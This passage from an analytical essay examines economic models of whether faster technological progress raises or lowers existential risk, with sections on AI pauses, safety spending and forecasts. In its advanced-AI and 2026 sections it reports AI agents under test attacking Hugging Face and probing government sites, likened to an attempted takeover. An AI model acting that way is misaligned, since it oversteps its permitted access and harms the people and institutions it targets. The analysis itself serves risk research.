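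The calculation assumes that the present year is worth having. Someone who thinks the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs everything good in human life would prefer to skip this year. If later years will be better, that person should want to advance progress whether or not doing so also brings humanity's end forward. Ord accepts that this argument could be correct, but says it is very different from the usual case for progress.

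### A bet on the better futures

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a published reply to Ord, argues that histories with a fixed end probably contain much more value than those that end in self-destruction. A civilisation that destroys itself has probably ended before it could spread beyond one planet, and has probably governed itself badly. The reply concludes that if the two kinds of history are equally likely, it makes sense to bet on the more valuable kind and advance progress. It also acknowledges that this would be a bad bet if, say, self-destruction were fifteen times as likely as a fixed end and a fixed-end history were only ten times as valuable.

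But in Ord's calculation, the value of advancing progress by a year is the difference between the final quality of life and today's, however many years lie between. The reply should therefore compare histories by their final quality of life rather than their total value. If one history is ten times as valuable as another only because it lasts ten times as long, an advance is worth no more in it. The reply's argument works if longer histories also end at a much higher quality of life, which is plausible if quality keeps growing but not if it levels off early.

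### The chance of catastrophe and the time before it

Ord's result with a moving end is consistent with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's claim that speed favours survival, because they measure different things. In Ord's example, humanity's end is certain with or without the advance, and only its date changes, so his result concerns the value of the time before the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume no end date, and their result concerns the probability that a catastrophe ever happens.

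In a note to the essay, Ord explains how his two cases would look in a model with yearly risks. If the end is fixed, an advance doesn't change the chance of surviving to each future date. If the end moves, the advance shifts all of those survival chances to earlier dates. He adds a third possibility, in which the advance brings forward the hazard rates instead, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

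Suppose the next two decades each carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and the world is safe after that. The chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If progress jumps ahead by ten years today and the hazard rates move with it, the world skips the first decade's risk and the chance of survival rises to 90%. If the schedule of survival chances moves instead, the world faces the first decade's risk all at once during the jump, and the chance of survival stays at 81%. Ord identifies the first case with state risk and the second with transition risk.

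## Does the danger come from having technologies or from introducing them?

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, if technology jumped overnight from its present level to the highest it will ever reach, the world would skip all the risk in between. A commenter in *Existential risk and economic growth*, discussing an early draft, expects such a jump to carry a lot of extinction risk of its own. The model leaves that risk out because it covers only the danger of having technologies, not the danger of introducing them.

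Much of the disagreement between the models comes from this difference. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed assumes state risk, which a society can reduce by leaving the dangerous state sooner. In Jones's roulette model, all the risk comes from doing research, so the only way to reduce it is to do less research. Beckstead's break-even calculation compares the two kinds of risk.

### One formula for both dangers

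In the last part of their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress as well as on the level of technology:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ · x^β

A is again the level of technology, Ȧ is the speed at which it rises, and x is the share of possible consumption that people consume. The new exponent, ζ (zeta), measures how strongly the yearly hazard depends on speed. If ζ is 0, speed doesn't affect the hazard and only state risk remains. If ζ is above 0, introducing technologies is dangerous, and α determines whether later ones are more dangerous to introduce than earlier ones.

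Trammell and Aschenbrenner use Bostrom's 2019 comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which might destroy the civilisation that draws them. In their formula, each ball raises A by one unit. The question is whether drawing several balls at once is more dangerous than drawing them one after another.

To answer it, leave out safety spending for now by setting x to 1, and add up the risk by level of technology, as in the model of state risk. Dividing the hazard by Ȧ gives

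X = ∫ δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

Doubling the speed therefore multiplies the risk of crossing any stretch of technology by 2^(ζ−1).

| ζ | Yearly hazard when speed doubles | Risk of crossing the stretch when speed doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | × 0.5 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | × 2 | unchanged |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 |

At ζ = 1, doubling the speed makes each year twice as dangerous but halves the time the crossing takes. If every ball has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending civilisation, drawing a hundred carries a risk of about 9.5%, whether that takes ten years or a thousand. Jones's roulette and AI models implicitly set ζ at 1, so in them society's chance of survival depends heavily on where it stops, but not on how fast it gets there.

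If ζ is below 1, introducing technologies together is safer than introducing them one after another. This could happen if some of them protect against others. A tool for designing viruses, for instance, is less dangerous if a fast way of making vaccines arrives in the same year rather than ten years later. If ζ is above 1, introducing technologies faster adds risk. Two laboratory accidents at once, for example, might overwhelm hospitals that could have coped with either alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't estimate ζ.

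Faster progress makes the coming year more dangerous whenever ζ is above 0, but slowing down makes survival more likely only if ζ is above 1. Evidence that the world becomes more dangerous when invention speeds up would therefore show that introducing technologies carries some risk, but not that slowing down would improve the chance of survival.

### Slowing down is not a small version of stopping

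For any ζ above 0, the formula gives a hazard of zero if progress stops completely, so stagnation is the safest path. The world then never develops later technologies or faces their risks. But slowing down can raise the total risk, because the world still develops those technologies and takes longer to do so. Suppose ζ is 0.5 and technology advances at a hundredth of its former speed. The yearly hazard falls to a tenth of what it was, but the same progress takes a hundred times as long, so the total risk is ten times as high.

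The formula multiplies its terms, so when ζ is above 0 and Ȧ is zero, the hazard is zero, however dangerous the existing technologies are. The formula therefore can't describe a world that ends all research but keeps its nuclear arsenals. Describing that world requires adding a separate state risk.

Society might keep changing even if technology stood still. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, gives the movement against nuclear power as an example. Pressure for economic growth continued, so delaying nuclear power led to more coal burning rather than less electricity use.

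### How safety spending moves the threshold

Now bring back the planner. When technologies arrive faster, the yearly hazard rises, so each sacrifice prevents more risk and the planner makes larger ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk if

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

Before safety spending begins, the threshold is still 1.

With the values from their simulation, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the new threshold is 5. It is so high because the planner responds to faster progress by cutting consumption. If ζ is 2 and the speed of progress doubles, the yearly hazard would quadruple without a response from the planner, and the risk of crossing a stretch would double. But their formula for the planner's choice implies that people cut their consumption by about 43%. The yearly hazard then rises by only 32%, and because the crossing takes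 half as long, its total risk falls by 34%.

That is a drastic sacrifice for a temporary acceleration. A society that responded less would have a lower threshold, and one that didn't change its safety spending would have a threshold of 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also add the condition that survival is possible without consumption falling to zero only if β exceeds α + ζ, which limits how large ζ can be. If α is at least −1 and γ is at most 2, which they call a standard estimate, every ζ that allows survival is below the threshold. At γ = 3 and β = 2, however, the threshold is only 2. If α is −1, a ζ of 2.5 still allows survival but is above the threshold, so a brief acceleration raises risk.

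A higher γ makes speed less helpful, even though a high γ was favorable in the model of state risk. People with a high γ give up more of their consumption as they grow richer. But further cuts quickly become painful, so they respond to a sudden rise in danger with only a small cut.

The result applies only to brief accelerations because a longer one would also change the value of the future, which affects how much the planner spends on safety. Under state risk alone, faster growth always makes the future more valuable. Here it brings danger as well as wealth, so the value of the future could rise or fall.

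The high threshold also assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example with two risky experiments, in which people can halve the risk by halving their consumption. They have to do this for two periods if the experiments happen one after the other, but for only one if the experiments happen together.

This is reasonable for some kinds of protection. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases reduces the risk from every relevant biological experiment by the same proportion, however many are under way. It is not reasonable for laboratory safety equipment, because two laboratories working at the same time need two sets. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula gives too much weight to shared protection. They think that in other plausible models, policy would probably not make faster progress tend to lower risk.

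### The safest speed

If technologies are dangerous both to have and to introduce, a society can move too slowly or too quickly. A simple example, which is not from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, shows what determines the best speed. Suppose existing technologies create a constant background risk of b per year, and introducing new ones adds c·g² per year, where g is the growth rate of technology and c is a constant. This corresponds to ζ = 2, with no change in safety spending.

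Take a stretch over which technology rises about 2.7-fold. Crossing it takes 1/g years, or fifty years at 2% growth, so the cumulative risk is

b/g + c·g

The first term falls as growth speeds up, and the second rises. The total is lowest when they are equal, which happens at

g = √(b/c)

With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the safest growth rate is 2% if c is 2.5 and 10% if c is 0.1. The table gives the chance of catastrophe during the crossing.

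| Growth rate | c = 2.5 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 19.1% | 18.2% |
| 1% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 9.5% | 5.1% |
| 4% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 22.9% | 2.0% |

Someone who believed the first column would leave a 2% growth rate alone, while someone who believed the second would want to raise it fivefold. Yet at 2% growth, the total hazard would be 0.2% a year in the first case and 0.104% in the second, and estimates of existential risk are far too imprecise to tell these apart.

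More generally, slightly slower growth reduces the risk of the crossing only if introducing technologies causes more than 1/ζ of the present yearly hazard. That threshold is half at ζ = 2, two-thirds at ζ = 1.5 and about 91% at ζ = 1.1. At ζ = 1 or below, slowing down never helps, however much of the danger comes from new technologies. Arguing for slowing down therefore requires showing both that introducing new technologies causes much of the present danger and that this danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of introduction.

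In the example, the safest growth rate is √(b/c), which is above zero whenever b is. This is consistent with the claim, which 2PM quotes from the December 2025 revision of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, that the safest growth rate is positive as long as there is any state risk. The safest rate can still be very low. If c is 2.5 and the background risk b is 0.001% a year, it is 0.2%, a tenth of the rate in their simulation. They also claim that the safest rate "may easily be high", but whether that is true depends on how dangerous the present world is compared with the process of changing it.

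### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are mainly a state risk. As long as the arsenals exist, a crisis or a false alarm could start a war in any year, even if nobody invents anything new. They also posed a transition risk when they were introduced. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and that worry ended with the test.

This doesn't by itself show that faster progress would make nuclear war less likely in the long run, because progress would also have to lead to a safer state. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that advances in game theory may have made the world less vulnerable to nuclear war. But a society could also leave the dangerous state without any new technology, by dismantling the weapons, since knowing how to build them is much less dangerous than having thousands ready to launch.

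### Engineered pathogens

The main argument for treating engineered pathogens as a state risk is that the people who might use them already exist. The blogger Noah Smith makes this argument in his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (2026). He points to doomsday cults and to individuals who might want to destroy civilisation, and thinks sufficiently capable AI will probably give them the means unless others take adequate precautions. If he is right, the danger will last as long as such people can make these pathogens and nobody can reliably stop the spread, even after the technology has become familiar.

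Research on pathogens also carries a transition risk, because a new strain could escape from a laboratory. If each experiment has an independent chance of an accident, ζ is 1, and doing the same experiments faster doesn't change the total risk.

The two dangers call for different responses. Ending the experiments would prevent further accidents, but it would not reduce the danger from a method that scientists have already published. Reducing that danger requires better defences, which a general halt to research would delay.

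### Advanced AI

Advanced AI is harder to classify. Bostrom regards it mainly as a transition risk. On this view, the critical period is when developers first build systems more capable than people. If those systems are safe, they can help keep later ones safe, and the danger passes.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts AI in both categories. Using a model is a state risk, because the longer it is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model is a transition risk, because nobody yet knows the new model's properties. Gan assumes that the transition risk depends on how far capabilities advance, not how fast, so ζ is 1 for that risk.

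Gan's main scenario again starts from the AI Futures Project's example, with its 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan assumes, rather than estimates, that state risk and transition risk each make up half of the cumulative risk. Although Gan doesn't make this calculation, the assumption implies that if development took twice as long and people were no better protected at each stage, the state risk would double, the transition risk would stay the same, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 87.5%. If development took no time at all, the chance would fall to 50%. In this scenario, delay helps only if people use the time to make AI safer.

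Real incidents can be hard to classify as dangers of having technologies or of introducing them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports safety researcher Paul Christiano's view that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. Because the attack happened during a test, it looks like a danger of introducing new systems. But if agents already in general use could do the same, the danger would continue even if nobody trained another model.

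Many people in the AI industry believe that speed itself adds to the risk. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies warn that development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Christiano puts the odds of an AI takeover at about even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His figure combines the effects of haste and of taking the easiest route, so it can't be used to estimate ζ.

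There are two ways to model this concern. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, it could mean that ζ is above 1 for AI, so that each advance becomes more dangerous when the next one follows sooner. In Gan's model, the danger of each advance doesn't depend directly on speed, but safety research gradually reduces it. Slower development then helps if the research done in the extra time reduces risk by more than the longer exposure to dangerous systems adds.

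## Does safety keep pace when technology speeds up?

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, faster progress brings both danger and protection sooner, because the planner chooses more safety as people grow richer. Real protection may also depend on how many years researchers have had to work on it, or on whether rival governments can agree. If research and agreement don't speed up along with technology, the case for faster progress weakens and can become a case against it.

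### Protection on a fixed schedule

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example of this. Danger grows with technology, while protective policies and tools improve on a schedule that technology doesn't affect:

δ = A · x, with A = (1 + t)^k and x = (1 + t)^(−2)

A lower x means better protection, and k determines how fast technology advances. The cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1 and infinite when k is 1 or more.

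| k | Cumulative risk | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

The hazard starts at 1 per unit of time, which is 0.1% a year if the unit is a thousand years. If it started a tenth as high, the chance of survival would be 90% at k = 0, 82% at k = 0.5 and 37% at k = 0.9, but still zero for k of 1 or more.

Faster progress still shortens the time spent at each level of technology, but the world now reaches each level with less protection. For example, at k = 0.5, technology reaches four times its starting level at t = 15, when the hazard is 1/64. At k = 1, it reaches that level at t = 3, when the hazard is 1/4. The hazard is sixteen times as high, but the world passes through that level eight times as fast, so the risk there doubles.

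Most protection probably depends on both time and technology. We can model this as x = (1 + t)^(−2) · A^(−b), where b measures how strongly better technology improves protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't include this case, but it is easy to calculate.

| b | Survival at k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 14% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 26% | 14% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 37% | 51% | 61% |

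Faster technological progress raises the chance of survival only if b is above 1, meaning that an advance in technology improves protection by more than it adds to the danger.

### Work that needs calendar time

AI safety is the usual example of work that can't be hurried. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential risk and economic growth*, cites two arguments of this kind. Wei Dai argues that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower growth gives people more time to correct the imbalance. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power, so doubling the budgets for both safe and unsafe AI would speed up work on unsafe AI more.

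Another commenter replies that safety depends on the resources people spend on it, not on how much time they have, since a poor and reckless society might waste an extra decade. The commenter concedes that if advanced AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of growth in Aschenbrenner's model may never materialise.

Technology can also make safety research more productive. According to Gan, Dario Amodei argues that today's AI models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. That suggests b is above zero for AI, but nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

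### What a month of delay buys

Gan builds a model of AI development around this unknown. A company's computing power doubles every six months, and the company divides it among serving customers, research on stronger AI models, and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard of every later AI model by multiplying it by e^(−S).

In the model, extra computing power can replace only some of the time that safety research needs. Half of normal learning requires no dedicated computing power, because the company learns from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. Raising that share from 5% to 100% therefore makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

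Gan bases the productivity of research on the AI Futures Project's guess that a cautious regime would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and attributes the whole reduction to a twelve-month pause. On this assumption, a month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so the hazard halves in about eight months, compared with 20 years in Beckstead's example. Gan's estimate of productivity is probably too high, because the regime would do more than add time.

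To decide whether a short pause is worthwhile, compare the hazard that new knowledge would remove later with the hazard of using the present model in the meantime:

value of a month = m × H − w

Here m is the monthly rate at which knowledge lowers the hazard, H is the remaining cumulative hazard, and w is the monthly hazard while development is paused. At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, H is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so a month's pause reduces the cumulative hazard by about 0.117. The first month of a pause would be worthwhile even if research were only a fiftieth as productive. Gan doesn't make this last point, which depends on the assumption that early models are fairly safe and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. By month 16 of the 18-month scenario, a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little hazard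 left to prevent.

The best time to pause also depends on whether early lessons still apply to stronger models. If they do, a twelve-month pause works best if it starts immediately. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 15% when the company moves its capability research into safety during the pause. If half the knowledge becomes obsolete along the way and research on the strongest models is three times as productive, the best time to start is around month nine. The chance of catastrophe is then 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

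If safety research achieves nothing, slowing AI development can increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power, so that development takes 30 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with every dangerous model. Requiring researchers to use AI models that are 21 months old raises the chance by 16.8 points, because most of the delay from that rule comes near the end of development.

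However, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later moves through the most dangerous levels faster. If introducing models faster were disproportionately dangerous (ζ above 1), this speedup could make the pause harmful.

A regulator might also promise that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed 4.9% a month and that no stage of development will be more than a year late. Gan shows that no policy can meet both limits if research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. Devoting the whole first year to safety, and most computing power after that, meets both if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. At exactly 69%, the overall chance of catastrophe is 8%. At half the assumed productivity, a rule that only slows the company to stay under the risk limit delays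 it by 25 months and raises the overall chance of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points. A cap on monthly risk can therefore increase total risk if the company has to spend many months just below the cap.

### If nobody plays the part of the planner

Gan assumes that the company obeys the rules. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the stronger assumption that the whole world chooses safety policy as a single rational planner would. Carl Shulman objects that this assumption removes most of the problem. He argues that such a planner would never have built nuclear arsenals and would have prepared well enough to stop COVID-19 early. Real countries bear only part of the harm they risk causing, and politicians think about their own careers. Countries also build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and growing richer doesn't remove that fear.

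These failures affect the case for speed differently. Suppose the world consists of four equal countries, each of which counts only its own losses. With the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, each country would tolerate roughly three times the hazard that a world planner would accept, and the chance of long-run survival would fall from 65% to around 30%. But the hazard would still fall as people grew richer, so moving technology forward would make survival more likely.

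Fear of conquest could eliminate the link between wealth and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that only a severe and lasting policy failure would overturn their result.

Their simulation can give a rough idea of how long it would have to last. Suppose the world spends nothing on safety until a political settlement on a fixed date, then follows their planner's policy. The next table, which is not theirs, shows how cumulative risk changes if technology grows at 3% instead of 2% a year until the settlement, and at 2% afterwards.

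| Years until the settlement | Added risk before it | Later risk skipped | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.005 | 0.022 | −0.017 |
| 50 | 0.030 | 0.037 | −0.007 |
| 75 | 0.109 | 0.048 | +0.061 |
| 100 | 0.317 | 0.056 | +0.261 |

Faster growth becomes harmful if the policy failure lasts a little over fifty years. But if prosperity brought about the settlement, faster growth would also end the failure sooner, and the argument for speed would still hold. Whether faster growth is harmful therefore depends on why policy eventually improves, as well as on how bad it is now.

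### How far policy falls short

One test of present policy is whether society spends as much on safety as its own interests would justify. Jones (2025) asks how much people who care only about themselves should spend, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* In his baseline, AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and spending can eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP on safety halves the removable part, and each further year's GDP halves what is left of it. He again values a life at $10 million.

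Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Across a wide range of assumptions, the average recommended spending is above 8%, and at least 1% is justified in most cases. He notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during COVID-19 to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

But the March 2025 version of the paper seems to contain a mistake in units. Its equation appears to count ten years of benefits from the spending against one year of its costs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs more than a year and a half of GDP, while by Jones's figures, eliminating the avoidable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP.

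Correcting this has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. At a 1% risk, the best amount to spend is then zero, and a rough calculation suggests the same is true in most of the cases Jones considers. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best amount is 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and the original 15.8% at a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimates of existential risk from AI were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so anyone who accepts those estimates can still justify heavy spending.

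Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives better evidence that governments spend too little, because it starts with the cheapest measures. It proposes spending $400 billion over a decade, about $1,200 per American, which would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction is worth about $10,000 to each American at Jones's value of life, so the spending is worthwhile for them even if the rest of the world pays nothing. The yearly cost, $40 billion, is 400 times Ord's rough figure for what the world spent specifically on existential risk in 2020.

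Shulman and Thornley therefore base their case on ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead of duties to distant generations. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, a forum post on the same work, they claim that governments following this analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as governments devoted to the long-term future. If so, policy could improve greatly without any change in people's values, which supports Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument. But reducing the risk would already benefit voters, and governments have not acted on that.

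The simulation can't show whether present spending on existential safety is a failure. Its planner spends nothing on safety until about 2050, because even the first measures are expensive in the model. If Shulman and Thornley are right about cheap measures, the failure has already begun, because a sensible planner would be spending now.

### The pauses and the accord of 2026

Events in 2026 show that AI developers respond to danger. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported a broader halt in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, and OpenAI said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. No law required these pauses, and they had a commercial cost.

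They also came after something had gone wrong, so they offer little reassurance about a catastrophe that leaves no second chance. For scale, a complete two-week halt at the start of Gan's scenario would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73.6%.

Competition also limits how long a company will wait. A company has little reason to stop alone if it expects a rival to run the same risk anyway. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer commit to pausing if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the behaviour Shulman describes.

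Governments feel similar pressure. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea of a race with China. One of them, Marc Andreessen, opposed AI safety regulation, arguing that Chinese dominance was the greatest risk. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord could make later rules easier to write, since companies would already have auditors. But it is voluntary, so a company can abandon it when competition makes compliance a disadvantage, which is when a planner would most want the company to comply.

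### Speeding up protection alone

With differential technological development, a society can set different speeds for protective and dangerous technologies. In the fixed-schedule example, suppose protection improves as (1 + t)^(−3) instead of (1 + t)^(−2). At k = 1, the chance of survival rises from zero to 37%, with no change in the pace of dangerous technology. Faster protective work lowers risk in every model here that includes protection, as long as the work succeeds and doesn't also speed up dangerous technology.

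For AI, Gan considers a rule that moves computing power from customers to safety and leaves capability research alone. The rule causes no delay, and if the safety research turns out to be useless, it leaves the risk unchanged, whereas a general slowdown would raise it. The rule is hard to enforce, because inspectors can tell training a model from serving customers more easily than safety research from capability research. A company could relabel its ordinary research as safety work and continue at the same pace.

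The option to fund safety work weakens the general arguments both for slowing technology down and for speeding it up. People who fear that safety is falling behind can fund it instead of slowing everything else, and people who want faster growth have less reason to accept its dangers. General acceleration can still raise risk if protective work gains less from extra money and talent than dangerous work does, as Yudkowsky believes is true of AI.

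### Who gets there first

The single-planner models also leave out who develops a dangerous technology first. If careful developers lead, slowing only them may let someone less careful overtake them. If everyone slows together, the order need not change. Gan uses an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead in AI, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

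Whether a slowdown is worth the risk of being overtaken depends on how much more dangerous the rival is. Suppose the leader has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe at full speed and a 40% chance if it slows down, while the rival has a 90% chance. Slowing down is then safer unless the rival is more than 70% likely to overtake. If slowing down reduced the leader's own risk only to 70%, a 25% chance of being overtaken would cancel the benefit. The risk of being overtaken is therefore a stronger reason to avoid a slowdown when the slowdown would do little to reduce the leader's own risk.

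Competition between developers can also make faster progress more dangerous. If the leader speeds up, its rival may be frightened into cutting corners, and published research or stolen models may help both developers. Acceleration reduces the risk from this competition only if it widens the careful developer's lead, and there is no reason to expect that when all technology speeds up equally.

### Collapse and tyranny

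The models count a collapse as harmless if civilisation recovers, but a recovered civilisation could have to face the same dangers again. Suppose crossing a dangerous period carries a 5% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of a collapse that sends the world back to the start. The chance of eventually getting through is 0.75/0.80, or 93.75%, compared with 95% if collapse were impossible. This difference slightly strengthens the case for speed if collapse is a state risk, like nuclear war, but strengthens the case for going slowly if hasty development causes the collapse.

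Permanent tyranny can count as an existential catastrophe, but it fits the models less well because its causes may be quite different from those of extinction. A ruler who controlled the world could end arms races and enforce strict safety rules, so the risk of extinction might fall even as people lost much else that they value. A planner's willingness to pay for safety also doesn't protect people once someone else makes the decisions.

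Stopping growth wouldn't remove all the risk from totalitarian regimes, as a commenter notes in *Existential risk and economic growth* when estimating what risk would remain. Faster progress helps if it spreads power or improves defences against surveillance and force, but it does harm if it gives one group a decisive lead before anyone else can respond. Then slowing down is safer only if others use the time to constrain that group.

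## Which numbers decide the answer, and what is known about them

Five inputs can each reverse a conclusion in these models. Economists have measured one of them, the curvature of utility, many times, but their results fall on both sides of the value at which the conclusion reverses. The evidence for the other four is mostly judgement.

| Input | Models that depend on it | Where the answer changes | Evidence |
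|---|---|---|---|
| Background risk | Beckstead's break-even point, Jones's limit on adopting AI, the safest growth rate | In Beckstead's example, earlier AI is safer if other risks exceed about 0.13–0.18% a year | Good for natural disasters, judgement for the rest |
| Risk added by speed (ζ) | Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of transition risk | ζ = 1 if safety policy doesn't respond, and 5 with the planner in their simulation | No measurements |
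| Curvature (γ) | Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Jones, Growiec and Prettner | γ = 1 | Many measurements, which disagree |
| Discount rate | Clancy, Jones's limit on adopting AI | In Clancy's preferred version, 0.05% or 1.4% a year, depending on the forecasters | Partly an ethical choice |
| Returns to safety effort | Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Jones on safety spending, Gan | β = α, below which wealth can't buy lasting safety | One estimate, for small amounts of spending |

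### Why history doesn't reveal the risk added by speed

The exponent ζ measures how strongly the yearly hazard depends on the speed of progress. Even a perfect record of past hazards might not reveal it. If technology grows at a constant rate g, its speed is always g times its level, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard function without safety spending becomes

δ = δ̄ · g^ζ · A^(α+ζ)

The path of the hazard then depends only on the sum of α and ζ. If historians established that the hazard had doubled every time technology doubled, the sum would be 1, but very different pairs of α and ζ would fit that record equally well.

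| α | ζ | Total risk of future progress if speed doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | halves |
| 0 | 1 | stays the same |
| −1 | 2 | doubles |

To tell these apart, researchers would need periods in which technology advanced at clearly different speeds. Jones notes that American living standards have grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, so there is little variation to study.

### Background risk

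The risk from nature is the best measured. The upper bound of one in 870,000 a year comes from the long record of natural catastrophes and from how long other mammal species typically survive. It excludes weapons, engineered diseases and AI, so it can't be used to estimate total risk.

Estimates that include human-made dangers are much higher but have much less evidence behind them. Stern's 0.1% a year is an illustrative assumption. Shulman and Thornley start from a 1.85% chance of existential catastrophe in a decade, or about 0.19% a year, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this figure is based on Ord's educated guesses.

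The most careful forecasts used in these models come from the 2022 tournament that Clancy relies on. About 170 people took part, half of them superforecasters and half subject experts. They made forecasts alone, then debated them within their own group and then with the other group, revising them after each stage. Clancy considers the results the best available. But the organisers could offer prizes for accuracy only on questions about 2024 and 2030, and the two groups still disagreed after dozens of hours of work per person.

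The median expert put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity at 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 0.25%, 1.5% and 4%. Between 2030 and 2050, these answers imply a yearly risk of about 0.36% for the experts and 0.06% for the superforecasters. After 2050, both groups' answers imply about 0.05%. Yearly rates calculated from medians are rough, but the two groups seem to disagree mainly about the next few decades, and the experts' answers imply a yearly risk that rises and then falls.

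The gap is much wider for extinction. Clancy uses each group's answers to infer a yearly extinction risk from engineered pathogens. The risk he infers from the experts' answers is 143 times the superforecasters' figure, which is only about 1.4 times the upper bound for natural disasters.

The next table puts these figures into Beckstead's calculation, assuming a 5% risk from AI. The last column shows how slowly safety research would have to reduce AI risk for a one-year speed-up to lower total risk, assuming the research removes a constant percentage of AI risk each year.

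| Estimate of other risk | Per year | Break-even rise in AI risk | Earlier AI is safer if halving AI risk takes more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters, upper bound | 0.00011% | 0.0023% | 30,000 years |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.00016% | 0.0032% | 22,000 years |
| Engineered pathogens, experts | 0.023% | 0.46% | 150 years |
| Stern | 0.1% | 2% | 35 years |
| 2008 survey, all risks except AI | 0.165% | 3.29% | 21 years |

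Although the two groups' forecasts are far apart, bringing AI forward does more harm than good on either one in Beckstead's example, where 20 years of research would halve AI risk. Both forecasts leave out nuclear war and every other danger except pathogens, so the true thresholds are less extreme. But a speed-up would be worthwhile in this example only if all the other dangers together were more than seven times the experts' figure for pathogens.

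The 5% estimate for AI risk comes from people other than the superforecasters, which weakens the comparison. Only the ratio of AI risk to other risk matters, so someone who combines a low estimate of one with a high estimate of the other can get almost any answer. If the superforecasters put AI risk at 0.05%, a hundredth of that estimate, their threshold would fall from 22,000 years to about 220.

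The AI figure is uncertain too. In the survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the mean estimate was above 10%, higher than the median. Lashkari (2023), commenting on Jones's work in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, lists reasons to distrust such answers, including overconfidence and the wording of the questions.

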